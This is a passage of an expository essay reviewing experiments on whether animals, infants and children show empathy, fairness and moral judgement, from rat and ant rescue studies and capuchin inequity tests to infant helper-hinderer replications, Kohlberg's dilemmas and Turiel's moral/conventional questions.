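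The experiment used 40 rats in four groups of ten. Two groups had first learned to press the bar to avoid a shock, and then gone without shocks until they stopped pressing. The other two had no training. One trained and one untrained group saw the hanging rat, and the other two groups saw a hanging Styrofoam block. Each rat had five ten-minute trials.

| Group | Mean presses with a hanging rat | Mean presses with a hanging block |
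|---|---|---|
| Trained | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| Untrained | 17.6 | 5.4 |

The untrained rats pressed the bar at least as often as the trained ones, so a fear of shock learned in training probably doesn't explain the result. The comparison with the block rules out the explanation that the rats were curious about the bar or enjoyed working the hoist. Rice and Gainer also noticed that a rat often pressed promptly when the hanging animal squeaked after a quiet period.

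But distress wasn't the only difference between the rat and the block, which didn't squeal, move or smell like a rat. Rice and Gainer admitted that the presence of another rat might have made the animals more active and so more likely to hit the bar. They planned a further test with a rat that was not hanging. The amount of help was also small. If each press lowered the hoist for 15 seconds, as it had in training, about 15 presses gave the hanging rat less than four minutes on the floor out of fifty.

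Rice and Gainer called the behaviour altruistic because they had defined altruism as one animal's behaviour that relieves another's distress. That definition depends only on the result, so a rat that just wanted quiet would satisfy it. J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley tested that possibility in 1963 by playing recordings to rats, and found that the animals would press a bar to turn off plain noise, with no suffering rat nearby. Rats therefore press bars to end unpleasant sounds, and a squeal is an unpleasant sound. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific*, from the University of Kansas, likewise says that a rat may respond because it wants to reduce the other's distress, or may respond to a distressed rat just as it would to an inanimate stimulus.

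Rice's later paper, *Aiding behavior vs. fear in the albino rat* (1964), reports that 58 rats each watched another rat receive shocks but did not press a bar that would have ended them. The watching rats showed clear signs of fear, and they responded the same way to recorded squeaks alone. Sounds seem to have been enough to frighten them, so their fear is no evidence that they understood another animal's plight. The experiment also shows that catching another's distress, if that is what happened, does not by itself lead to helping. These rats may have been too frightened to help, while those beside the hoist may have been agitated enough to act.

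### Freeing a trapped or soaked companion

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues at the University of Chicago improved on the hoist experiment. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one of each pair in a narrow transparent tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam. The free rat could release its cagemate by tipping over the tube's door. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. Science in the Classroom's *Rats to the rescue!* reprints their paper with notes for students.

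Of 30 free rats, 23 became regular door-openers, taking about seven days on average to learn. Only 5 of 40 control rats did. Twenty of the controls had an empty tube, eight had a tube with a toy rat in it, and twelve had an empty tube and a free cagemate on the other side of a perforated barrier. These controls rule out explanations based on an interest in opening doors, an interest in objects inside tubes, or general excitement at having another rat nearby. The rats froze at first when the door fell over but later did not, which suggests they had come to expect the result.

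In 2011, the presenter of the radio programme Science Friday asked Ben-Ami Bartal's colleague Peggy Mason whether the free rat only wanted its companion to stop making noise. Mason replied that the researchers had picked up alarm calls in only 13 per cent of the sessions, and that rats also opened the door when there were none. A wish for quiet is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the free rats might still have wanted to get rid of some other unpleasant sign of distress, such as a smell. However, they stayed near the tube, circled it, dug at it and touched the trapped rat through the holes, whereas an animal usually keeps as far from something unpleasant as the arena allows.

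In a further test, the researchers put the free rat in an arena with two tubes, one holding its cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. The free rat opened both about equally quickly and left some of the chocolate for the other rat in roughly half the trials. When the other tube was empty, it ate nearly all the chips. The researchers concluded that rats value freeing a companion about as much as getting chocolate. This is a reasonable measure of the motive's strength, but it does not identify the motive, because a rat might also value company about as much as chocolate.

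A rat that frees its cagemate normally gets a companion, so the most serious rival explanation was that the rats wanted company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues changed the setup so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena. Over eight weeks, nine free rats kept opening the tube when it held a cagemate and mostly stopped when it was empty. Curiosity would probably have worn off in that time.

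However, all nine had already spent twelve days in the original arena, where company was the reward for opening the door, and they may have kept opening it out of habit. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues tested this in 2014 by starting with the separate compartment. Their rats became slower to open the door over the sessions, and sped up only when the trapped rat came out into the same space as the free one. The researchers concluded that a desire for social contact could explain the rescues.

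In 2015, Nobuya Sato and his colleagues found better evidence against the explanation that rats free each other only for company. They put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and its cagemate could open a door to let it out onto dry ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that rats that had been in the water themselves learned to open the door faster, and that rats that could either free the companion or get food usually freed the companion first. In another of Sato's tests, the cagemate was not in distress, and the rats did not open the door for it. A rat that wanted only company should have opened the door then too. It might have wanted company more when the other rat was upset, but then the wish for company looks less like an alternative to concern. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel later found that rats would learn to release a soaked companion even when doing so gave them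 no contact with it.

These experiments make it unlikely that company is the whole explanation, though it probably contributes. They leave open whether the rat wants to relieve its companion's distress or its own. In 2016, Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats mostly stopped freeing trapped cagemates but still opened tubes that held chocolate, so the free rat's own unease seems to be part of what drives the rescue. The rat may be trying to calm itself, but the result would be the same if it had to be upset to notice or care that its companion was in trouble, much as human sympathy often begins with some unease.

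An easy exit would separate these explanations better, but the free rat in the original arena could only keep its distance from the tube.

Ben-Ami Bartal et al., in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that white rats freed white strangers as readily as cagemates, so a rat does not need to know another rat to help it. But they generally did not free strangers of a black-hooded strain unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Because experience affects which rats they help, they are unlikely to be giving a fixed response to any trapped rat. Their selectivity also makes the motive less admirable than newspaper headlines suggested, though people's sympathy is often partial in the same way.

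In 2025, laboratories led by Li Zhang and Weizhe Hong in California reported that mice attend to unconscious companions. A mouse that found another under anaesthetic sniffed and groomed it, then licked and bit its mouth and pulled at its tongue. Mice did this more for animals they knew, and often removed an object the researchers had placed in the unconscious mouse's mouth. The mice that received this attention recovered sooner than those left alone.

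An unconscious mouse does not squeal or struggle, so the helper cannot have been trying to silence it. The helper also gets little company from the other mouse while it is unconscious. But the helper need not have expected its licking and biting to speed the other's recovery. Mice may have an inherited tendency to lick and bite a familiar animal that does not respond, perhaps with growing force until it moves. A better test would give the helper a new way to revive the other mouse, such as a lever that clears the anaesthetic from the unconscious mouse's chamber.

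### Rescue by ants

Ants rescue their nestmates, which is a reason for caution about inferring empathy from a rescue. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and her colleagues tied down *Cataglyphis cursor* worker ants with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug the sand away, pulled at the trapped ant's limbs and bit at the thread. They did not do this for ants from other colonies, or for nestmates that were unconscious and so could not signal.

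The ants' behaviour has several of the features that impress people in the rats. The ants help selectively, they do so only when the victim is in difficulty, and they target the cause of the trouble. Few biologists would conclude that ants feel for one another. In 2012 Marco Vasconcelos, Nowbahari and their colleagues used the ants to argue that the experiment with trapped rats had not shown empathy either. An animal can evolve to free its relatives because they share its genes, and a chemical signal may be enough to trigger the behaviour.

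Other ant behaviour supports this reading. Timberlake describes rove beetles that spend the winter in ants' nests and tap the ants with their legs and antennae as hungry young ants do. The ants feed them, although they are not young ants, because the ants are responding to the pattern of touch. De Waal, who is generous in the motives he attributes to apes, also thinks that ants probably share food from very different urges than chimpanzees do.

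So selective and accurate helping is not enough to establish empathy. But the ants do not show that rats lack it. Rats have brains much more like ours than ants do, show signs of stress when a companion is trapped, and help less when a drug reduces their anxiety. Nobody has comparable evidence for ants. The ants are most useful for checking controls, because if ants would pass a control, passing it is weak evidence of empathy in a rat. The chocolate test gives slightly stronger evidence, because it makes helping compete with something else the rat wants. A test that required a new method of rescue would be stronger still, since evolution could not have prepared the animal for it.

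### Unequal pay

Sympathy is one part of what people call morality, and fairness is another. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to hand a small token back to an experimenter in return for food. They tested the monkeys in pairs, with 25 exchanges each per session, and each monkey saw its partner's exchange just before its own. The monkeys were usually happy to work for cucumber but preferred grapes. There were four conditions:

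- Both monkeys exchanged tokens for cucumber.
- The partner exchanged a token for a grape, and the subject exchanged one for cucumber.
- The partner got a grape without doing anything.
- The experimenter displayed grapes but gave them to neither monkey.

Monkeys refused to hand over the token or accept the cucumber much more often when their partner got a grape, and more often still when the partner got it without trading a token. Some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Over the course of testing, refusals became more common when the partner was eating the grapes but rarer when the grapes were only on display, so the sight of better food alone cannot explain the refusals.

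A monkey that refuses cucumber after seeing a person hand out grapes may be disappointed with the person. It had reason to expect a grape, and it need not have compared its treatment with its partner's. Jan Engelmann and his colleagues tested this explanation on chimpanzees in 2017. They varied whether a person or a machine gave out the food and whether a partner was present. The chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when it came from a person, and the presence of a partner made no difference. They seem to have had expectations about how a person would treat them, but this does not amount to a sense of fairness.

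The original effect is also in doubt. In 2024 Oded Ritov and his colleagues pooled data from 23 studies covering 18 species and found no evidence that animals refuse food because another animal gets more. They looked only at tasks in which an animal accepts or rejects what it gets, but most of the evidence comes from such tasks. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2025 study by Radovanović and colleagues as support for an aversion to inequity and as a challenge to the disappointment account. The question is still open, but a single study of capuchins is no longer enough to support what popular accounts claim.

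Even if capuchins dislike getting less than their partners, de Waal does not think this amounts to a full sense of fairness. He says a monkey with such a sense would have shared its grapes because it felt it had received too much, and his monkeys did not share theirs.

Chimpanzees show a more promising concern with exchange. De Waal's team recorded grooming in the morning and nearly 7,000 interactions over food later in the day. Adults were more likely to share with a chimpanzee that had groomed them. They did not share more with everyone, which rules out a general good mood after grooming and suggests that chimpanzees remember who has done them a service. De Waal compares the resulting attitude to gratitude. It could also be a learned preference for useful partners, and even a grateful chimpanzee need not think that it owes the groomer anything.

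### Rules without an idea of right

The experiments on helping give some support to the view that some animals help because they care about another animal's condition. The evidence is strongest for rats, because researchers have ruled out more rival explanations for them than for other animals, although rats may still help to relieve their own unease. Apes have been given fewer controlled tests of this kind, but their targeted helping and consolation are what one would expect from an animal that cared about another. Their close ancestry with humans also makes such concern more probable to begin with. None of these findings suggests that the helper thinks it is doing the right thing, because a rat that wanted its companion out of the tube would behave the same way even if it had no opinion about whether it ought to free it.

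Discover's *Morals, Apes, and Us* denies that rule enforcement among rhesus monkeys amounts to a moral code, which it takes to rest on beliefs about right and wrong. Such behaviour may still look like better evidence of moral concepts. The monkeys attack group members who find food and do not share it. When researchers showed food to 26 males from outside the group, none of them called to announce it, and the other monkeys never attacked them, even after discovering them with the food. The monkeys thus seemed to apply a rule to members but not to outsiders.

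Cleaner fish show why the article's caution is justified. The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, but it prefers their mucus, which they need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the larger fish may punish a cleaner that takes mucus, and a male cleaner will chase away a female that does so. The male's own interest is enough to explain the chase, because he works alongside her and loses a meal if the larger fish leaves. He need not be enforcing an agreement. Self-interest may also explain why a rhesus monkey attacks a groupmate that has food, since the attacker can gain food or deter a competitor.

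To show that an animal in such cases has an idea of right, researchers would need to see it object to breaches that do not harm it, and sometimes apply the same standard against itself. In the capuchin experiment, the monkey given the grape could have applied the standard against itself by refusing the grape, but it did not.

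## Experiments on infants and toddlers

The capuchin that objected to unequal rewards was the one that had received the cucumber, so it had a stake in the outcome. Studies of infants can avoid this difficulty by showing them a dispute in which they have no stake, such as one puppet obstructing another. Infants cannot explain what they make of the scene, so researchers record what they reach for, how long they look, how their facial expressions change and how much their pupils dilate.

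Nearly all infants will make moral judgements a few years later. That makes it tempting to commit the error Dewey described and read the finished judgement back into an early reach or glance. The claim that babies have a moral sense can mean at least four things:

- They prefer individuals who help others to individuals who hinder them.
- They want people in difficulty to get help.
- They expect people to follow rules.
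- They judge some acts to be wrong.

A child could like a boy who shares his sweets, want her crying brother comforted and expect visitors to take off their shoes, all without thinking that anyone who acts otherwise is doing something wrong.

### The helper and the hinderer

In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom described an experiment with wooden shapes that had large eyes. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched one shape try to climb a hill. It failed twice, and on the third attempt either a second shape (the helper) pushed it to the top or a third (the hinderer) pushed it back to the bottom. The infant watched these scenes until it lost interest, and then an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

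Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. When the shapes pushed an object without eyes up or down the hill, infants showed no preference, so they probably weren't just drawn to upward pushes. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the capacity to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is unlearned.

An adult sees helping and hindering in this scene, but an infant may instead notice how the shapes move. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top and lay still when it ended at the bottom. The other two shapes both collided with it. Infants might enjoy the bouncing and dislike the collisions, and reach for whichever shape they associate with the bouncing.

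They tested this on ten-month-olds. When the climber bounced at the top, as in the original experiment, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight infants chose each. In a separate test without bouncing, seven of eight infants preferred a neutral shape to the helper, which is consistent with infants disliking collisions.

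The reversal is hard to explain if infants were judging the shapes by whether they helped. But the groups were small, and Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time under the more usual two-tailed test, which counts results in either direction.

Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber's eyes mattered too. The climber's eyes pointed uphill in her earlier experiment, but Scarf's climber had loose googly eyes, so infants may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top. In her new tests, infants preferred the helper when the climber gazed uphill, even if the climber did not bounce, but showed no such preference when its eyes were loose.

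*Friend or Foe?* reports an experiment with human actors that leaves less room for an explanation like Scarf's. One actor pushed a girl and comforted a backpack, while the other comforted the girl and pushed the backpack. Both actors therefore displayed equal aggression and kindness, and differed only in who or what received each. Ten-month-olds more often took a toy from the actor who had comforted the girl. Children of 29 months also favoured that actor when they answered in words. A liking for smiles or gentle movements cannot explain these results, but a preference for someone who is gentle with people would be enough to do so.

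### Attempts to repeat the result

Several laboratories failed to find the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice, with different experimenters, to replicate a study in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. Neither attempt succeeded. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and showed an animated version of the hill scene to infants of 14 to 16 months. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

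The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies in many laboratories at once. Kelsey Lucca, Hamlin and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. In the social condition, about 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison condition where the shapes pushed an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split.

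In 2007, 26 of 28 infants (93 per cent) had chosen the helper. Lucca and her colleagues' sample was large enough that it would almost certainly have revealed even a much weaker preference, such as 65 per cent. They concluded that the effect in the hill scene is weaker than people had thought, does not exist, or develops later.

The study has limits. The laboratories discarded the data of more than two in five infants, although there is no obvious reason why those infants would have been the ones who liked helpers. They showed the scene on film so that every infant would see the same thing, whereas the infants in 2007 had watched a live show. They tested only one scene, so the result provides little evidence about how infants respond to scenes with dropped balls or stolen toys.

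*The Study of Early Social Evaluation* defends the preference, arguing that the failures should be weighed against studies of how infants respond to physical harm, comforting, sharing and other conduct. Some of those studies measured more than reaching. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, and estimated that 64 per cent prefer the character who helps, comforts or acts fairly (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68). The estimate was similar across ages and types of scene, but it differed between live shows and films, and was lower in studies with larger samples.

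Larger studies found smaller effects, which is a reason for caution. Small studies often overestimate an effect, because those that happen to find a big one are more likely to be published. The analysis detected no such publication bias, and small teams may also run the procedure more carefully than a large consortium can. But if the larger studies are more accurate, the true figure is below 64 per cent.

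Hamlin has meanwhile found the preference for helpers again by another method. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants recorded puppet shows over Zoom. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. The infants then looked more at the helper than at the hinderer. This makes it harder to attribute the ManyBabies result to the use of film, although these infants were older, saw a different scene and showed their preference by looking. According to the notes to the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin has recently had trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory but not online, which is the opposite of what one would expect if infants needed a live show.

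Testing more infants would not necessarily resolve this. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of the consortium's first decade, reports that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that current methods have limits that larger samples alone cannot remove. Testing a thousand infants would give a precise estimate of which toy they reach for, but if they sometimes choose the nearer toy or a favourite colour, that estimate may still be a poor guide to what they think of the characters.

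The hill experiment therefore no longer supports the claim that nearly all infants prefer helpers by six months. Infants probably do have some preference for helpers in some scenes, but it is weaker and less dependable than it seemed in 2007.

A newer study, published in 2025 by Alessandra Geraci, Hamlin and colleagues, supports the claim that the preference is innate. Five-day-old babies, who had had little time to learn about helping, attended more to scenes of helping than to scenes of hindering. But looking longer at one scene shows only that a newborn can tell the two apart and finds one more absorbing, which she could do without forming a view of anyone in it.

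### What liking a helper involves

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* says that infants' preference for the helper in the 2007 result "is not yet full-fledged moral judgment". An infant may reach for the helper because a helpful companion is likely to be useful, just as adults choose the faster of two plumbers without thinking the slower one immoral.

Infants may also treat helping as evidence about a relationship. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) reports that infants expected a helper to behave similarly in a new situation only if the recipient was the same. They seem to have concluded that the helper cared about that individual, rather than that the helper was good.

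Gill and Sommerville (2023), in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, showed children aged 14 to 27 months a person who either helped or hindered someone else, and who then shared things fairly or unfairly between two recipients. Children who had seen her help looked longer when she shared unfairly, apparently because they had not expected it. Those who had seen her hinder looked equally long at both outcomes. The children linked two kinds of conduct that adults would call moral, but they may only have been predicting what she would do, as a tenant can expect a bad landlord to cheat him without approving of cheating.

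Adults who call someone kind still allow for the occasional lapse. In their later experiments, Woo and colleagues had a puppet behave one way four times and the opposite way once. When the inconsistent act came last, the results were mixed, and the infants did not seem surprised by it. When it came first, they showed no sign of favouring the more helpful puppet. So at 11 months, infants may respond to what they have just seen without forming an opinion of anyone's character.

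### Toddlers who help

Liking a helper is also different from helping others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants both help and hit other people at increasing rates by their first birthday, and by their second birthday most sometimes try to comfort someone in distress.

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, published a study testing whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult. The adult had a different problem in each of ten tasks. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up towels and could not reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a control version in which he had no such problem. In the control for the peg task, he threw the peg down on purpose.

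Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once. They usually did so within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the difficulty, and he neither rewarded nor praised them. In most tasks, they did the same thing much less often in the control version. This rules out the explanation that toddlers simply like handing things to people or opening cupboards. They must have had some grasp of what the adult was trying to do and been willing to help him do it.

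Toddlers' reasons for helping are less clear. A toddler may care about the adult, enjoy joining in with what he is doing, or dislike seeing a task left unfinished. She may also have learned at home that handing things back pleases people, since families give young children a lot of encouragement when they help.

In a second study, published in 2008, Warneken and Tomasello tested how rewards affect helping. Each time 20-month-olds helped an adult, some received a small toy, some received praise and some received nothing. When the adult later needed help but no longer gave toys or praise, the children who had received toys helped less often than those who had received nothing. Praise did not have this effect.

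The toys may have replaced a motive the children already had, so that they came to treat helping as a way to earn toys. Or the children may have been disappointed when the toys stopped, as the capuchins and chimpanzees may have been when a person gave them the worse food. Either way, the children who never received anything kept helping, so toddlers do not need a material reward to help. The study does not show whether they wanted to be helpful or wanted the adult to have his peg.

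### Pupil size and the wish to see someone helped

Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello found a way to separate those two motives. Pupils widen when a person is aroused as well as when the light dims, so an eye tracker can detect arousal in a child who cannot describe it. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012), they had two-year-olds watch an adult who needed an object he could not reach. One group was free to help. In a second group, parents held the children back while another adult helped. In a third, parents held them back and nobody helped.

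The children's pupils responded in much the same way when somebody else helped the adult as when the children helped in person, and differently when the adult got no help. Parents held the children back both when somebody else helped and when nobody did, so being held back cannot explain the difference between those two groups. A child who wanted the credit, or the fun of fetching, should have stayed aroused when somebody else stepped in. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello concluded that young children want the person helped, whoever does it, and they took this as a sign of genuine concern for others' welfare.

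The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but pupil measurements can't establish the second. Pupils also widen with interest, surprise, fear and mental effort, and their size alone does not reveal whether a feeling is pleasant or what it is about. Experimenters can control for light by measuring the pupils while every child looks at the same neutral picture, but this does not control for the other causes. A child who was uncomfortable watching the adult struggle, and wanted only to feel better, would also calm down no matter who ended the struggle, just as the agent in the lever example that wants quiet does not mind who presses the lever.

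A child might also help because an object out of place bothers them. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) later found that two-year-olds tended to bring an adult the object he needed rather than another that was equally out of place, so a wish for order is unlikely to explain their behaviour. Children might also help to relieve their own discomfort. Researchers could test this by letting them play an absorbing game in another room and seeing whether they still came back to help.

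### The torn picture

Researchers can use a similar measure to test whether children respond differently to different kinds of wrongdoing. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed three-year-olds, four-year-olds and university students a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game incorrectly. In all three age groups, participants' pupils responded differently to the two transgressions. However, the transgressions differ in many ways besides the kind of rule broken.

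Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt (2023), in *Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions*, removed most of those differences by showing every infant the same act. They tested 72 infants aged 18 months, with 24 in each of three conditions. Two women sat with a picture and two tools, an upper and a lower one. In the first condition, one woman told the other to tear up the picture with the upper tool. In the second, she told her to use the lower tool, and in the third, she told her not to tear the picture because that would make her sad. In every condition, the second woman then announced that she would destroy the picture, paused, and did so with the lower tool. Depending on the condition, she had used the wrong tool, followed the instruction or caused harm.

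During the pause, the researchers recorded which tool the infants looked at. Those who had heard that she should use the upper tool looked towards it more than those who had heard that she should use the lower one. They had evidently followed the conversation and expected her to do as she was told. The other two measures were the change in pupil size from before the announcement to after the tearing, and whether the infant's face, voice or behaviour indicated concern:

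| What the instructor had asked for | Average increase in pupil diameter | Infants who showed concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tear it with the lower tool (no violation) | 0.07 mm | 4% |
| Tear it with the upper tool (conventional violation) | 0.04 mm | 0% |
| Do not tear it (moral violation) | 0.16 mm | 33% |

The infants' pupils widened more at the harmful tearing than at the use of the wrong tool. Surprise doesn't explain this well, because the woman had disobeyed in both cases. The researchers took their first measurement after the conversation and found no difference between the groups, so hearing the word "sad" had not left the infants more aroused from the start. The instructor did not cry or look upset, so the infants could not have caught her distress and had to work out from her words that she would mind.

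This is better evidence of sympathetic concern than pupil measurements alone, because the coding of expressions helps to identify the kind of arousal. Only one infant in the study showed signs of personal distress. Still, two-thirds of the infants in the moral condition showed no visible concern, and the positive result rests on about eight who did. The pupil result is also less clear than it looks, since the published averages suggest a borderline difference between the harmful tearing and the permitted one. Kassecker and colleagues call for a replication with larger samples.

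The researchers describe the infants as understanding the act as distinctively moral. But an infant who felt sorry for the instructor could produce the same results without any opinion of the woman who tore the picture. In the wrong-tool condition, the infants seem to have expected the woman to use the tool she was told to use, but their pupil responses showed no sign that they minded when she didn't. So infants can expect people to follow an instruction without visibly objecting when they don't, and they might also feel concern for a victim without objecting to the act. To test this, researchers could have the wind tear the picture, or have the woman tear it by accident. Infants responding only to the instructor's loss should be equally concerned however the picture is torn, while infants responding to a wrong should react more strongly when the woman tears it on purpose.

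### Signs that a child judges an act wrong

Clearer signs of judgement appear in the third year. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that by their third birthday children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property and show guilt over their own misbehaviour. The protests are the kind of evidence missing for monkeys and cleaner fish, since the child objects to wrongdoing that does her no harm. Guilt suggests that she also applies the standard to herself.

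A child who protests when someone's property is damaged may only dislike the damage or be repeating a rule she has heard at home. Her protest is stronger evidence of moral judgment if she stays silent when the owner has agreed to the damage, and stronger still if she objects even when an adult has permitted it. Once she is about three, researchers can also ask her about such cases directly, much as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg questioned older children, and use her reasons as evidence.

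## Moral interviews and experiments on human motives

A child who can talk can explain why she thinks an act is wrong, which no rat or infant can do. But she may understand more than she can put into words, or she may give a reason that did not affect what she did. The same is true of adults, who have had more practice at giving reasons that sound moral.

### Reasons given to Piaget and Kohlberg

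The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier, and why. In one pair from *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), John opens a door on his way to dinner, knocks over a tray he could not have known was there, and breaks fifteen cups. Henry breaks one cup while trying to sneak jam. Younger children often called John naughtier because he had broken more cups. Older children usually chose Henry because of what he was trying to do. Piaget concluded that young children judge acts by the damage and by adults' rules, and come to judge by intention only later.

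The stories do not test this very well, because the child who means no harm also does far more damage. A five-year-old might understand that John had an accident and still be more struck by the fifteen broken cups. Researchers who kept the damage the same and varied only the intention found that much younger children take intentions into account. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, describe the old view of young children as "fundamentally wrong".

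The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave boys and young men harder cases. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging ten times what it costs him to make the drug that might save her. Heinz cannot raise the money, and the druggist will not wait for it. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg was not interested in whether a boy said yes or no. He scored the boy's reasons, and sorted them into six stages, two at each of three levels:

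| Level | A reason to steal the drug | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | Heinz needs his wife | He would go to prison |
| Conventional | A good husband would do it | The law forbids theft |
| Postconventional | A life matters more than property | The druggist has rights too, which a just society must protect |

Kohlberg's interview tests how well someone can argue about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. A man might argue that a life matters more than property, yet not steal the drug if his own wife needed it. In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the research on moral reasoning and conduct and found that the two were related in most studies, though often not strongly. Knowing someone's stage of moral reasoning therefore helps only a little in predicting how they will behave.

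People may also think of their reasons after they have made up their minds. Jonathan Haidt, an American psychologist, told people a story about incest between a brother and sister who took careful precautions against pregnancy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people objected that a child might have birth defects, and when reminded of the precautions, they dropped that reason but still judged the incest wrong. Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgments almost instantly and find reasons for them afterwards. Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied in 2015 that many participants did not believe the story's assurances of no harm, so their reasons may have been more sincere than Haidt thought.

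Even if Haidt is right, the people he interviewed did judge the siblings' act to be wrong. They had the concept of wrongness and could apply it, but could not defend their use of it. A method that scores justifications will therefore underrate people who judge well but argue badly, and overrate fluent talkers. The same problem arises when researchers score language models by Kohlberg's stages.

### Would it be wrong if no rule forbade it?

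Kohlberg thought that children under about six understand "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished". His former student Elliot Turiel doubted this and devised questions that a young child could answer with a yes or a no. He described a misdeed, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked:

- Is it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if the school had no rule against it?
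- Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?

He also asked children for their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer differently about the two kinds of misdeed by age four, and often earlier. They say pushing is wrong everywhere because it hurts, but wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule or custom forbids it. Researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and in autistic children.

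Turiel's questions work like the door in the lever example. A child who uses "wrong" for whatever adults forbid and one who uses it for whatever hurts people will both call pushing wrong, but their answers will differ if the teacher permits pushing.

Critics have mostly attacked the further claim that this pattern of answers distinguishes moral judgments from other kinds. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who had never agreed that moral judgments must have these features. One defence is that psychologists can discover what moral judgments are by finding out what clear examples have in common, much as chemists did with gold. This requires the clear examples to share these features, but most of the studies used only schoolyard misdeeds.

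Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked adults about more serious acts, including slavery and the whipping of sailors. They were more willing to accept a whipping on a ship three hundred years ago, when it was normal and legal, than one today. Turiel's criteria would therefore class their objection to whipping as conventional, like an objection to pyjamas, and that is hard to believe. But they may have been excusing an officer who knew no better, rather than approving of what he did. Other researchers have challenged the study's methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open.

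People also make judgments that fit the moral pattern without mentioning harm. In a 1991 study by Turiel and his colleagues, many American students said that incest would be wrong whatever the law or custom, but justified this by appealing to what is normal or natural. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people think it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host has said that anyone may. He concluded that strong feeling, here disgust, produces the moral pattern. When Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly, 71 per cent said that it had affected the other guests.

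An observer can miss a harm that the person judging believes in. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about an eldest son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. They judged this a serious wrong and, when asked questions like Turiel's, treated it as a moral offence, while Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder concluded that the Hindus' morality extended to acts with no victim. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the act did have a victim for the Hindus, who believed that the father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken. Calling the act harmless describes it from the observer's standpoint, which is James's fallacy.

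These disputes are about where morality ends and convention begins. They cast less doubt on the finding that four-year-olds mean more by "wrong" than "forbidden". That finding is good evidence that they have a moral concept, but it leaves open whether the concept ever stops them from pushing anyone.

### Psychopathic offenders

If there are people who know that harming others is wrong but do not care, psychopathic offenders are likely examples. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put questions like Turiel's to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British institutions. The psychopathic group distinguished much less between moral and conventional misdeeds and mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining their answers.

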